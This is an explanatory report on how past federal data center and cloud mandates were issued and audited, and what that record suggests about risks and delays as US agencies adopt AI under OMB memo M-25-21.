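# What Audits of Past Federal Technology Mandates Predict About Safe Use of AI in US Agencies

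## How federal technology mandates are issued and audited

Since 2010 the White House has ordered federal agencies to close data centers, to rent computing from outside providers over a network ("the cloud") and, since 2025, to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) quickly. A government-wide order to adopt or reform a technology is called a mandate. It is usually a memo from the White House budget office, and sometimes a law. Auditors have followed the older mandates for more than a decade, producing a long public record of what agencies do when ordered to change their technology fast. People disagree about how much that record predicts about AI, particularly the chatbots and other language tools now spreading through federal offices.

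### Who orders, who carries out, who checks

Most mandates come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the president's budget, which has leverage because every agency's funding request passes through it. Presidents also sign executive orders, which commonly leave the details to OMB. In January 2025, for example, President Trump signed an order calling for a revision of the previous administration's AI rules, and in April OMB issued the main AI memo now in force, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) classes such memos as "intermediate instruments", which convert broad principles into procedures an agency can follow. Congress issues mandates less often, but its statutes remain in force when the president changes, and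 they can require yearly audits.

OMB addresses its memos to agency heads, who for most of the period delegated the work to the chief information officer, a post Congress created in 1996 to manage an agency's computing. The first item of guidance in OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency Accountability and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) is about empowering these officers as strategic partners in agency decisions, which suggests that their standing is still not secure after thirty years.

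*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), OMB's memo M-24-10, also required agencies across the government to have a chief AI officer. An agency may give the title to an official who already holds a similar one, provided that person has significant expertise in AI. M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10, gives the officer conflicting duties. The officer promotes the adoption of AI, maintains the inventory (the list of AI uses that the agency must compile and report each year), oversees compliance with the risk rules, and may waive those rules for a particular system. The 24 largest agencies must also convene an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official.

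The Government Accountability Office (GAO) and inspectors general (IGs) audit agencies' work. GAO works for Congress and can compare agencies across the government. Each IG works inside a single department or agency and reports to both its head and Congress. Neither GAO nor an IG can compel an agency to do anything. They publish findings, make recommendations and later check what happened, but any pressure has to come from Congress, OMB or the press. In M-24-10, OMB suggested that agencies consider giving their IG's office a seat on the AI board. The list of board members in M-25-21 does not mention the IG's office.

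### How an audit works

Auditors start from criteria, which are standards already set by someone with authority, such as a law, an OMB target or an agency's own policy. They choose a sample of agencies or systems, gather evidence and report any gap between the evidence and the criteria as a finding. For each finding, they may address a recommendation to a named official, and the agency can respond before publication. The recommendation stays open until the agency carries it out.

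GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2019) shows the whole sequence from mandate to audit. A 2014 law required GAO to review agencies' data center inventories and strategies every year. GAO judged the agencies against OMB's targets for September 2018, which covered closures, savings and five measures of efficiency, including how long servers sit unused. It reviewed all 24 agencies in the program and asked six of the more successful ones what had worked. Its evidence consisted of the agencies' inventories, savings documents and strategic plans as of August 2018.

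Eleven of the 24 agencies had no plans to meet all their closure goals, and only two planned to meet every efficiency target that applied to them. GAO made 36 recommendations to 22 agencies. Eleven agencies agreed, three did not fully agree, one disagreed and seven took no position.

The evidence in such an audit comes largely from the agencies themselves. GAO assesses the figures but does not inspect several thousand server rooms. It has marked many recommendations from the 2019 audit "Closed – Implemented", but in many cases this means that departments met new targets, set after OMB rewrote the policy in June 2019, rather than the 2018 targets. The Department of Homeland Security closed its nonessential centers and obtained exemptions from OMB for the rest. Health and Human Services met three of four measures and got more than 70% of the way on the last, and GAO closed that recommendation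 too. None of this is improper, since a target can be a bad one, but a tally of implemented recommendations overstates how many of the original goals agencies reached.

GAO closed several of the 2019 recommendations based on evidence from December 2023, more than four years after the audit. GAO made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies in December 2023, and by July 2025 three agencies had carried out four of them, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That is a poor start, but after 19 months it is too early to treat the rest as refusals.

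IG audits follow the same steps within a single department. An IG can examine that department's contracts, records and systems in more depth than GAO can across two dozen agencies, but the findings may not hold elsewhere. Audit criteria for AI are still new. In 2021 GAO published a framework that gives auditors questions and procedures on governance, data, performance and monitoring, which helps where OMB has set no target.

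### The mandates since 2010

The table gives the orders that matter most for the comparison, six on data centers and the cloud and four on AI.

| Date | Mandate | Source | What it required of agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Federal Data Center Consolidation Initiative | OMB | List data centers and plan closures |
| 2010–11 | Cloud First | OMB | Prefer cloud services wherever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one exists |
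| 2011 | FedRAMP | OMB | Use a standardized security review for cloud services |
| 2014 | Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act | Congress | Give chief information officers more say over technology spending; report on data centers, with yearly GAO review |
| 2016 | Data Center Optimization Initiative | OMB | Meet set targets for closures, savings and efficiency |
| 2019 | Cloud Smart | OMB | Weigh security, purchasing and staff skills when moving to the cloud |
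| 2020 | Executive Order 13960 | President | Follow common principles for trustworthy AI and inventory its uses |
| 2022 | Advancing American AI Act | Congress | Keep AI inventories as a matter of law |
| 2024 | M-24-10 | OMB | Appoint chief AI officers; apply safeguards to AI that affects rights or safety, or stop using it |
| 2025 | M-25-21 | OMB | Speed up AI adoption; apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI |

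The AI orders have been less stable than this list implies. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order with more than 100 requirements for agencies, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. OMB said it changed its approach because the old one was too slow. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a widening gap in AI adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

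GAO counted 94 AI requirements that were government-wide or had government-wide implications as of July 2025. They came from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memos, and GAO included only those with work still due. Many apply to a single office. The Commerce Department, for instance, must develop technical standards, and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, must run an AI center of excellence. An ordinary agency's share includes compiling the yearly inventory, having a chief AI officer, keeping its AI policies up to date and following OMB's rules on AI contracts. OMB officials declined to meet GAO for the review, so GAO relied on its own reading of the documents, with written comments from the White House science office.

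### High-impact AI and the minimum risk practices

The safeguards in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to education, housing, credit, employment and other programs; access to critical government services; human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; or strategic assets, including classified information. A system that meets this definition is high-impact even if there is a human in the loop.

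OMB also presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk of people who seek to enter the country, deciding on benefits and screening job applicants. An official can conclude that a particular use does not meet the definition, but must notify the chief AI officer in writing.

For high-impact AI, agencies must carry out seven minimum risk practices:

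1. Test the AI before deployment under conditions that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and prepare plans to reduce the risks. An agency with no access to the model's code or data must test from outside, for example by putting queries to the service and observing the outputs.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering purpose, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, and costs. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in the development examines it, and the person who accepts the risk signs it.
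3. Monitor the AI in use for declining performance, security problems and harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate it, specifically for that system.
5. Ensure suitable human oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people whom an AI-enabled decision harms a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, and use it.

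Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they were following these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it. The officer can also waive a practice for a specific system, on a written finding that compliance would raise the overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. OMB wants a report of each waiver within 30 days, and agencies must publish a summary. The memo does not cover AI inside national security systems, and the intelligence agencies need not apply the practices.

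The earlier policy, M-24-10, had two labels, rights-impacting and safety-impacting, and a stricter deadline. Agencies had to comply by December 1, 2024 or stop using the AI, with extensions of up to a year. Much of the list is the same in both policies, and so is the wording on waivers. Brookings titled its article *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, while the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) stresses that the newer model is more flexible and leaves more to the agencies.

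Both descriptions are fair, but the seven practices omit three duties from OMB's 2024 memo. That memo required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, to offer a human alternative where practicable, and to test whether accuracy differed between demographic groups. In a smaller change, chief AI officers previously had to report to OMB within 30 days when they decided that a presumed case did not qualify for the label, but now provide these decisions when OMB asks. Agencies must still publish summaries, but OMB no longer automatically sees how they classify their own systems.

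### Changes since April 2025

M-25-21 appears to still be in force in December 2026, and OMB has added to it without replacing it. In M-26-04, a December 2025 memo on the language models that agencies buy, OMB treats the requirements of M-25-21 as current and asks agencies to check even free, open-source models against them (OMB, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). The General Services Administration's own purchasing rules took effect on October 19, 2026, with some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). In a separate June 2026 memo, the president pushed national security agencies to form closer partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

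*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, which requires extra risk management. Yet the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lists pre-employment screening as a presumed high-impact use. The two positions are consistent only if the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision, which is hard to establish when a busy recruiter sees a ranked list.

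Homeland Security revised its internal AI directive in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, found it mostly in line with the 2025 version, and its new language on sharing AI code matches M-25-21. The revised directive also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the officer can waive a prohibition indefinitely and without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices. A waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions for high-impact AI should still bind the department. The department's own prohibitions, such as the one on improper large-scale surveillance, seem to have no similar protection.

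On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI. The order left the legal definition unchanged and exempted existing rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Federal documents from late 2026 may therefore use either term for the same systems.

### Language models, chat tools and agents

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and it can write, summarize and answer questions. An agency can use one for a single task. For example, in 2024 Homeland Security Investigations, the criminal investigation branch of the Department of Homeland Security, tested a language model for searching and summarizing investigative reports.

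A chat tool, such as VA GPT at the Department of Veterans Affairs, is a general-purpose product that lets staff type requests to a language model about whatever they are working on. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists common uses of AI in agencies: researching a topic, summarizing documents, preparing first drafts, transcribing meetings and revising text.

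An agent is a language model with tools and permissions that let it carry out a task in several steps. The Food and Drug Administration announced in December 2025 that it was offering agents to all its staff for work ranging from managing meetings to supporting product reviews.

The high-impact label depends on how a tool is used. Drafting a newsletter with a chat tool is clearly not high-impact. If a benefits examiner asks the same tool whether an applicant qualifies and relies on the answer, that use is very probably high-impact, even though nobody has had to buy, install or approve anything new. OMB counts a significant change in context or purpose as a modification that calls for reassessment, but someone in the agency has to notice the change first.

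## Three views of what the record predicts

People who cite the older mandates in debates about AI fall roughly into three camps. Some expect the failures to repeat. Others, including the current White House, think the record mostly shows the harm done by moving slowly, and they blame the rules for the delays. A third group, largely specialists in how government works, doubts that audits are much of a guide to either problem. The camps overlap, and the writer Jennifer Pahlka makes some of the best arguments for two of them.

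### The failures will repeat

Renee Dudley, a cybersecurity reporter, spent much of two years investigating how the government and contractors such as Microsoft handled large changes in technology. In April 2026 she drew three lessons for AI in an article for ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom: nothing is free, an oversight program is only as effective as its resources, and "independent" reviews are only so independent. Set out as an argument, with the implicit steps filled in, the article comes to this:

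1. The government is adopting AI much as it adopted the cloud, in a hurry and on nearly identical promises.
2. When a supplier gives a product away, the customer tends to pay later, because leaving has become too much trouble.
3. A review program without enough staff will approve products that it has not fully examined.
4. Assessors whom the supplier pays have a reason to keep quiet about problems.
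5. AI reaches agencies through similar offers, the same review program and the same kind of assessor.
6. Therefore agencies will again depend on products that are hard to leave and that nobody independent has thoroughly checked.

The evidence for premise 2 is Microsoft's response to a run of cyberattacks in the early 2020s. It pledged $150 million in technical services and offered government customers a "free" security upgrade. Once agencies had installed the upgrade, switching to a competitor after the trial would have been cumbersome and costly, so they had little choice but to pay higher subscription fees. A former Microsoft salesperson told Dudley that the plan was "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft says its only goal was to meet an urgent request from the administration. Dudley sees the same risk in the 2025 deals that gave agencies AI tools for a dollar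 or less.

Premises 3 and 4 come from the record of FedRAMP, the security review program for cloud services. Dudley found that Microsoft wore down FedRAMP's reviewers over five years, until they authorized a major product, GCC High, despite serious reservations, partly because they lacked the resources to continue the review. Suppliers pay the private assessors who check their claims. FedRAMP's staff opened a "back channel" for assessors to pass on concerns that they might leave out of official reports for fear of losing clients. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, denies that payment by suppliers creates an inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards.

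Premise 5 makes this more than an analogy. Agencies mostly rent AI tools over a network, as they rent other cloud services, and FedRAMP now has fewer people to oversee them. The program was an early target of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting drive that Elon Musk led for its first four months, and says it runs with "an absolute minimum of support staff". Former employees told Dudley that it is now little more than a rubber stamp. GSA says that FedRAMP's oversight is stronger than before, and that its job is to give agencies enough information to make their own decisions about risk. Dudley responds that agencies often lack the staff for thorough reviews, so they rely on the supplier's claims and on assessors whom the supplier paid.

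A second version of the argument concerns whether agencies learn from past purchases. *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, an article in the trade outlet Biometric Update, describes an April 2026 audit of 13 AI purchases at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at GSA. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases. OMB wants agencies to share these lessons through an online repository, but officials told GAO they were not prepared to share them because their agencies' policies did not require collecting them.

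The audit gives two small examples of lessons that agencies did not document. In January 2023, VA retired a suicide prevention tool called SoKAT after deciding that it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the extra cost. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency, staff told a vendor that its model had difficulty distinguishing between types of dwelling. Another office could buy from the same vendor and have to discover the weakness for itself. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. Biometric Update predicts that without a better system for keeping lessons, agencies will go on "solving the same problems one acquisition at a time". GAO says only that agencies are missing opportunities to avoid mistakes.

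The argument that agencies will repeat past problems therefore depends only on their keeping the same purchasing habits and thinly staffed reviews, and on offices still having no reliable way to learn from one another. It does not depend on anyone in government being careless.

### Slowness is the greater risk

The administration sees the same fifteen years as evidence that the government was too slow. When the White House announced the new AI memos, Barbaccia described a widening gap that covered older technology as well as AI. On this view, the agencies that had no plans to meet their data center goals in 2018 are a warning about delay, and the forecast for AI should be about how long the public will wait for tools that already work.

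The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the memos rejects the previous administration's "risk-averse approach". It calls for chief AI officers to be "change agents and AI advocates" and for agencies to ensure accountability for AI through the processes they already use for other technology, without new layers of approval. Officials kept the safeguards for high-impact AI but want agencies to strongly promote lower-risk AI.

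Their best example is VA's use of AI to help clinicians find and analyze pulmonary nodules, small growths in the lung, during cancer screening. The White House reports that it improves detection. If so, a hospital that waits an extra year for approval will miss some nodules it could have found. Nobody will record those missed nodules as a failure of the approval process, but a mistake by the AI would very likely lead to an investigation.

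Secretary Pete Hegseth took the reasoning much further in the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote, "We must accept that the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks ..." Imperfect alignment presumably means AI that does not behave quite as intended. He gave no estimate of either risk. His claim rests on the premise that military AI is a race and will remain one for the foreseeable future. If so, a cautious military loses ground to a less cautious one.

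Under the strategy, the department's digital and AI office must arrange for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and this is to be a primary criterion in future purchases. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any non-statutory requirement. Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes security authorizations, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. The department will measure deployment speed and report it monthly for its seven leading projects, one of which gives three million civilian and military staff access to AI models. In a speech that month, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now regarded such barriers as "operational risks,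 not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

For evidence that process really does cause the delay, the best source is Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which draws on interviews with current and former technologists at eight agencies as well as on federal data. Several rules assume software that seldom changes:

- FedRAMP has relied on one large package of security documents, submitted at the start.
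- An agency's own security authorization follows an assessment at a single point in time, and a major change typically triggers another.
- Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, some surveys of users need OMB's approval, which can take six to nine months, although AI developers commonly improve their systems through feedback.
- Budgeting starts a year and a half before the fiscal year, so an agency has to guess what AI will be able to do, and cost, well in advance.

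A pilot launched under these rules may be obsolete before it reaches full scale. Where data exist, nearly 60% of reported AI uses were still in a pilot or an earlier stage. Technologists who got a project past the pilot stage stressed the value of a supervisor who had explicitly given them room to experiment.

Brookings agrees with the White House about the obstacles but only partly about the remedy. It notes that each of these requirements serves a purpose, and it gives as much weight to skills. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs that the government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, by the same Brookings researcher, concludes that the hectic drive of early 2025 may have made it harder for agencies to adopt AI. So one can see slowness as the main danger and still think that the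 government has been hurrying in the wrong way.

Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, describes in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024) how sensible rules become obstacles. A principle in a law or executive order passes down through the department, the bureau and the division, and each level writes its own, more specific version. The people who must sign off at each level usually cannot judge the technical question, so they take the safest reading, and a single refusal is enough to stop the work. In one case, an official who had absorbed the message that AI was risky told health researchers that certain programs could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic data analysis.

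Pahlka applied this argument to President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order directed agencies to consult the public and alluded to the procedure for making regulations, which according to GAO takes four years on average. A model would be out of date long before that. The order also included a right to opt out of AI and to appeal its decisions. Read literally, those provisions would have covered the machines the Postal Service has used to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. Pahlka accepts that AI needs constraints, but she expects rules to drift toward "potentially irresponsible lack of use" rather than recklessness.

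The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI took a different approach to speeding adoption, on the theory that people hesitate to use systems they do not trust. In an October 2026 report on that policy, GAO similarly writes that the department must develop AI responsibly so that troops can adopt it quickly and confidently. If that is right, some of what Hegseth calls blockers help produce the speed he wants.

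### Audits are a weak guide

David Powner was GAO's director of IT management issues, the post responsible for its audits of the data center and cloud mandates. In Federal News Network's *From first to smart, how the cloud now underpins every federal mission* (2025), he describes "good progress": agencies closed data centers, moved to the cloud and grew comfortable with it, and FedRAMP matured. MITRE, the nonprofit where he now works, quotes him on the scorecard Congress uses to grade agencies' technology management twice a year. He said he does not think the grades matter and would ask about outcomes: "If you look at data center consolidation, we saved billions."

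Someone who knows the audits well can still be optimistic, in part because auditors look for trouble. *Oversight is good news for state capacity*, a 2026 article from the Niskanen Center, the Washington think tank where Pahlka is a senior fellow, criticizes oversight as preoccupied with failure, partly because its job is to find waste and abuse. Loren DeJonge Schulman, an expert on government performance who served in the Biden administration, calls this "fire alarm oversight".

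Choosing which projects to audit based on complaints can greatly distort a forecast. Suppose 20 of 100 projects are in serious trouble, and auditors following up on complaints examine 15 projects, 12 of them in serious trouble. The auditors will find serious trouble in 80% of the projects they examine, although only 20% of all projects have it. Anyone who used the 80% as a base rate, meaning the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases, would overestimate the risk fourfold.

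GAO's yearly data center reviews covered every agency in the program, whether or not anybody had complained, so the 2019 figures do not have this bias. But in its 2026 audit of AI purchases, GAO limits its finding to "the selected agencies". Thirteen purchases at four of them can show what kinds of things go wrong, but not how often they go wrong across the government.

A second objection is that auditors can measure the wrong thing. Pahlka's example is the Federal Information Security Management Act, the law on securing government systems. Under the law, software teams are supposed to choose the relevant security measures from a list of about 300. In practice, Pahlka writes, managers routinely make them implement all 300, which can add months or years and takes time away from testing. An auditor who compared such a team's work with the list would find nothing missing, even though the software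 would be less secure than it might have been.

The same bias shows in the titles of reports. The Niskanen Center contrasts an audit and an evaluation by the inspector general at Health and Human Services. The audit is about missing cybersecurity language in contracts. The evaluation found that most children enrolled in Medicaid did not get timely follow-up care related to suicide, which is much closer to what the department is for. Evaluations follow looser standards than audits, and evaluation units, where they exist, are generally smaller than audit units. Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026) likewise want inspectors general to attend more to outcomes than to outputs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reforming GAO for the Twenty-First Century* proposes that GAO consider reviving "results audits", a practice from Comptroller General Staats's time as head of the office.

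Audits also leave out the harm caused by delay. Pahlka and Greenway (2024) write in *The How We Need Now* that "too often, the risk of inaction is not weighed against the risk of action." They think it is reasonable to order a study of the harm a new technology might do, but write that accumulated procedures can make such a study take years. The Defense Department's main purchasing framework began as seven pages and now exceeds 2,000. They describe a cycle in which critics attack an agency, officials protect themselves with more procedure, this worsens results, and the critics return. If they are right, auditors help produce some of the poor performance they later report.

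Audits can also come too late. In March 2026 the same inspector general reported more than $4 million in overpayments made to a Medicare contractor in 2018 and 2019. The Niskanen Center doubts that taxpayers will get the money back. It prefers the approach of the Justice Department's inspector general, who is monitoring the Bureau of Prisons' spending of $5 billion as it happens. An audit of AI that arrives several years late may describe a model the agency no longer runs.

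Outsiders would struggle to calculate a rate from the record. *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO during Its Leadership Transition* (Lips, 2026) counts more than 5,300 open GAO recommendations, many of them over ten years old. GAO used to publish all of them in a single file but has taken it down. Users can now look up recommendations only one agency at a time, which makes it hard to work out how many have been open for more than ten years.

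None of these critics wants to abolish auditing. The Niskanen Center calls it indispensable and cites GAO's figure of $62.7 billion in savings for fiscal 2025, or $68 for each dollar of GAO's budget. Lips also values the work and would like GAO to publish the estimates behind such figures so that others can check them.

Pahlka expects the results of agencies' AI use to depend far more on competence than on rules, which implies that failure rates will differ widely between agencies. She attributes the outcomes of two launches to capacity. The Internal Revenue Service assembled its own team to build a free tax-filing tool and improved it in quick cycles, and 90% of survey respondents rated the experience excellent or above average. The Education Department relied on rigid contracts for its new student aid form. It lost track of 70,000 emails containing proof of income that some applicants needed,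 and found them too late for some students to enroll. As far as she knows, neither project used AI. Both agencies answered to the same White House and Congress, and a single base rate for "federal technology projects" would have predicted both outcomes poorly.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions of fact.

1. Do agencies know what they run? Someone who expects a repeat will expect agencies' lists of AI to have the same sort of gaps as their lists of data centers, since agencies compile both themselves. A critic of audits will want to know whether the gaps did any harm.

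2. Do safeguards reach the AI that people really use? Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about risk measures. That could mean missing safeguards or only missing paperwork, and nobody can tell which from the forms.

3. Does security review keep pace? Dudley thinks that reviewers approve products they have not properly examined. Brookings describes reviews that are too slow and too static for products that change constantly. Both can be true of the same review. Shortening it would then fix only one of the faults, while more and better reviewers might help with both.

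4. Can agencies leave a supplier? The White House tells them to avoid lock-in, and Hegseth wants systems whose parts the military can replace at commercial speed. Dudley's evidence is that agencies which accepted a free upgrade stayed and paid. For AI, the test comes when introductory prices end.

5. Can the overseers do their work? In Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026), the nonprofit reports that inspectors general in Cabinet departments are completing fewer audits and fewer investigations. Pessimists will see a safeguard failing. The decline is awkward for everyone else as well, because fewer audits produce fewer findings however well or badly agencies behave, and a quiet record after 2025 would prove little.

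6. Is AI comparable at all? Brookings argues that agencies could understand and audit earlier technologies, including the cloud. An administrator can trace an odd result from a database step by step, but may be unable to reconstruct why an AI system suggested denying somebody a benefit. If that difference matters most, the old record is too optimistic. If AI improves so quickly that the faults auditors find have gone by the time they publish, the record may be too pessimistic, or simply about something else.

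## What happened when agencies had to count their data centers

The data center program has left the longest record of whether agencies know what they run. In February 2010 OMB told 24 departments and agencies to list their data centers so that they could close some. They had until the end of July to send a final inventory and until the end of August to send a plan with goals, a schedule and expected savings. In October OMB reported that all the agencies had submitted their plans.

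### The first two rounds

GAO's *Data Center Consolidation* (2011) found that one of the 24 agencies had submitted a complete inventory and none a complete plan. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had sent only a letter saying that it owned no data centers, which left 23 inventories to assess. OMB had asked for four kinds of information about each center:

- **Software:** the systems in the center, what they depended on, and what would become of them. Eight agencies gave complete information.
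- **Hardware:** the servers and mainframes, and how busy they were. Nine did.
- **Facilities, energy and storage:** running costs, electricity use and storage capacity. Three did.
- **Location and real estate:** where each center was, and the number and floor area of centers, server rooms and closets. Nine did.

Eight agencies had complete information in only one category, and another eight in none.

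The inventories rated "incomplete" had a wide range of gaps. For facilities, energy and storage, NASA supplied only a partial count of its server racks. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave the number and size of its data centers but left out its smaller server rooms and closets, and GAO marked OPM's location data as partial. The headline figure of one in 24 therefore doesn't distinguish agencies that missed whole sites from agencies that could not work out an electricity bill. Nineteen agencies had trouble getting data on power use. Several officials blamed OMB's deadlines, which were short.

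The plans had larger gaps. Twenty agencies gave no master schedule, twelve did not address costs and benefits, and nine did not address risk management. When GAO recommended that agencies fill the gaps, the Defense Department and the Social Security Administration did not agree to fill all of them.

OMB did not require agencies to document how they had checked their lists of data centers or to disclose the lists' limitations. Some agencies checked anyway. Agriculture interviewed the staff who had sent in data and visited data centers, Commerce queried suspect entries, and Treasury did two rounds of checks. Officials at Defense, Energy and NASA confirmed that nobody had verified their lists. The General Services Administration reviewed the submissions for completeness and reasonableness, but a reviewer who has only the list can spot a blank field, not a missing site.

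In May 2012 the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that the department had left more than 520 data centers at contractor-run sites out of its inventory. Two years later the inventory still listed only 57 centers, including closed ones. By late 2021 Energy had 96 open, even though the definition of a data center had become much narrower. It may have built a few in between, but the 2014 figure is hard to believe unless the department was still omitting most of the contractor sites or had decided that they did not count.

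After the first audit, OMB told each agency's chief information officer to sign a letter attesting that the plan was complete and stating how the agency had checked its inventory. It also dropped the software category from the inventory form. GAO's *Data Center Consolidation* (2012) found that three of 24 inventories were complete, and that only one agency, Commerce, had a complete plan. The letters were due with the plans, three months after the inventories, so they could not have improved the inventories in that round, and they do not seem to have improved the plans much either.

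OMB caused some of the confusion. It relied on task force meetings to tell agencies about the new inventory form, and did not post the form online or write to the chief information officers about it. Agriculture, OPM and the Small Business Administration filled in the old form, believing it was current.

### How many data centers were there?

The number of data centers that agencies reported rose almost sixfold in eight years and then fell sharply. The table combines figures from the 2012 audit, GAO's *Data Center Consolidation* (2014), GAO's *Data Center Consolidation* (2016) and later GAO reports. The 2018 total comes from the trade outlet FedScoop, which covered that year's audit data. The totals from 2014 to 2018 include centers that agencies had already closed.

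| Date | Data centers reported | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | 2,094 | Rooms over 500 square feet that met strict availability requirements |
| April 2011 | 1,590 | The same, at 23 agencies |
| September 2011 | 2,897 | Large and small facilities on agencies' lists |
| December 2011 | 3,133 | Facilities of any size (OMB's estimate) |
| July 2013 | 6,836 | Any size, at 22 agencies |
| May 2014 | 9,658 | Any size |
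| November 2015 | 10,584 | Any size |
| August 2017 | 12,062 | Any size |
| August 2018 | 12,166 | Any size |
| October 2021 | 1,746 | Open, purpose-built centers only |

The 2010 and 2018 data center totals are not comparable, because OMB dropped the size limit from its definition in October 2011 and added the word "closet" in March 2012. Agencies reported 2,094 data centers in 2010 and 12,166 in 2018, which would suggest that they found only 17% of their data centers in 2010. Holding the definition constant gives two very different estimates of that share.

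Under the broad definition, which covered facilities of any size, OMB first estimated that agencies had 3,133 data centers. Four years later, in 2015, agencies had identified 10,584. The comparison stops there because OMB issued a new policy in 2016. If all those rooms existed from the start, the first estimate missed 70% of them. This is an upper limit on the undercount, because agencies may have set up some of the rooms in between. The federal chief information officer attributed the early part of the rise mainly to the expanded definition and better reporting. But OMB's estimate already used the expanded definition, so the growth after that must largely reflect agencies counting server closets they already had.

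Under the old definition, the 2010 count of 2,094 data centers was too high by nearly 800. In the September 2011 inventories, agencies other than Defense had 648 large centers. GAO could not sort Defense's 936 facilities by size from its list, but an official later said, too late for GAO to check, that 645 were large. That makes 1,293 large centers, or 1,323 if the other 30 of unknown size were all large. Adding 520 contractor sites for Energy, and making the unlikely assumption that all were large, raises the total to only about 1,840. An OMB official attributed the change in the number of large centers to better data.

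The agencies' first list included hundreds of rooms that did not qualify as data centers and left out hundreds of sites at the Department of Energy alone.

Most of the later growth came from three departments. In May 2014 Agriculture, Defense and Treasury accounted for 6,722 of the 9,658 centers, or 70%. Agriculture considered only four of its 2,277 centers core facilities and planned to close nearly all the others. Most of these were presumably small server rooms in field offices rather than large data centers that had been overlooked.

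The most alarming account of the count, SiliconANGLE's *Federal data center consolidation plan goes awry with 2,000 'forgotten' facilities* (2015), described the program as a spectacular failure after GAO learned of some 2,000 centers it had not previously been told about. GAO's published total rose by only 926 between May 2014 and November 2015, which should temper that judgment. Agencies were reclassifying facilities all the time, so they may have dropped about a thousand entries while adding 2,000. Either way, the discovery came five years after the first inventories were due.

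The changing total also changed the closure target. OMB wanted agencies to close 40% of their centers by the end of fiscal 2015. That meant 1,253 closures in 2011 but 4,144 by 2015, because the list had grown and the goal now covered all non-core centers. Agencies had closed 3,121 non-core centers by then, two and a half times the first target but about a quarter short of the second.

### The savings

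Estimates of savings changed about as much as the number of centers. In their first plans, agencies expected to save about $700 million by 2015. A year later they expected more than $2.4 billion, while the president's budget assumed $3 billion. In 2013 GAO found that OMB was not measuring progress toward its savings goal, because it had not settled on a consistent way to track savings.

Nineteen agencies reported savings of $1.1 billion for fiscal years 2011 to 2013. Only three (Education, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Science Foundation) calculated actual savings from changes in their budgets or contracts. The other sixteen estimated theirs. Treasury, for instance, inferred its savings from the falling share of its technology spending that went to infrastructure. Actual savings would have been difficult to calculate because many agencies had no electricity meter on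 their data center rooms or shared the building with other offices.

Some of the errors made agencies look worse than they were. In 2014 GAO found that 11 agencies were underreporting their savings to OMB by about $2.2 billion for 2012 through 2015. Several cited poor communication inside the agency, and others could not give a reason.

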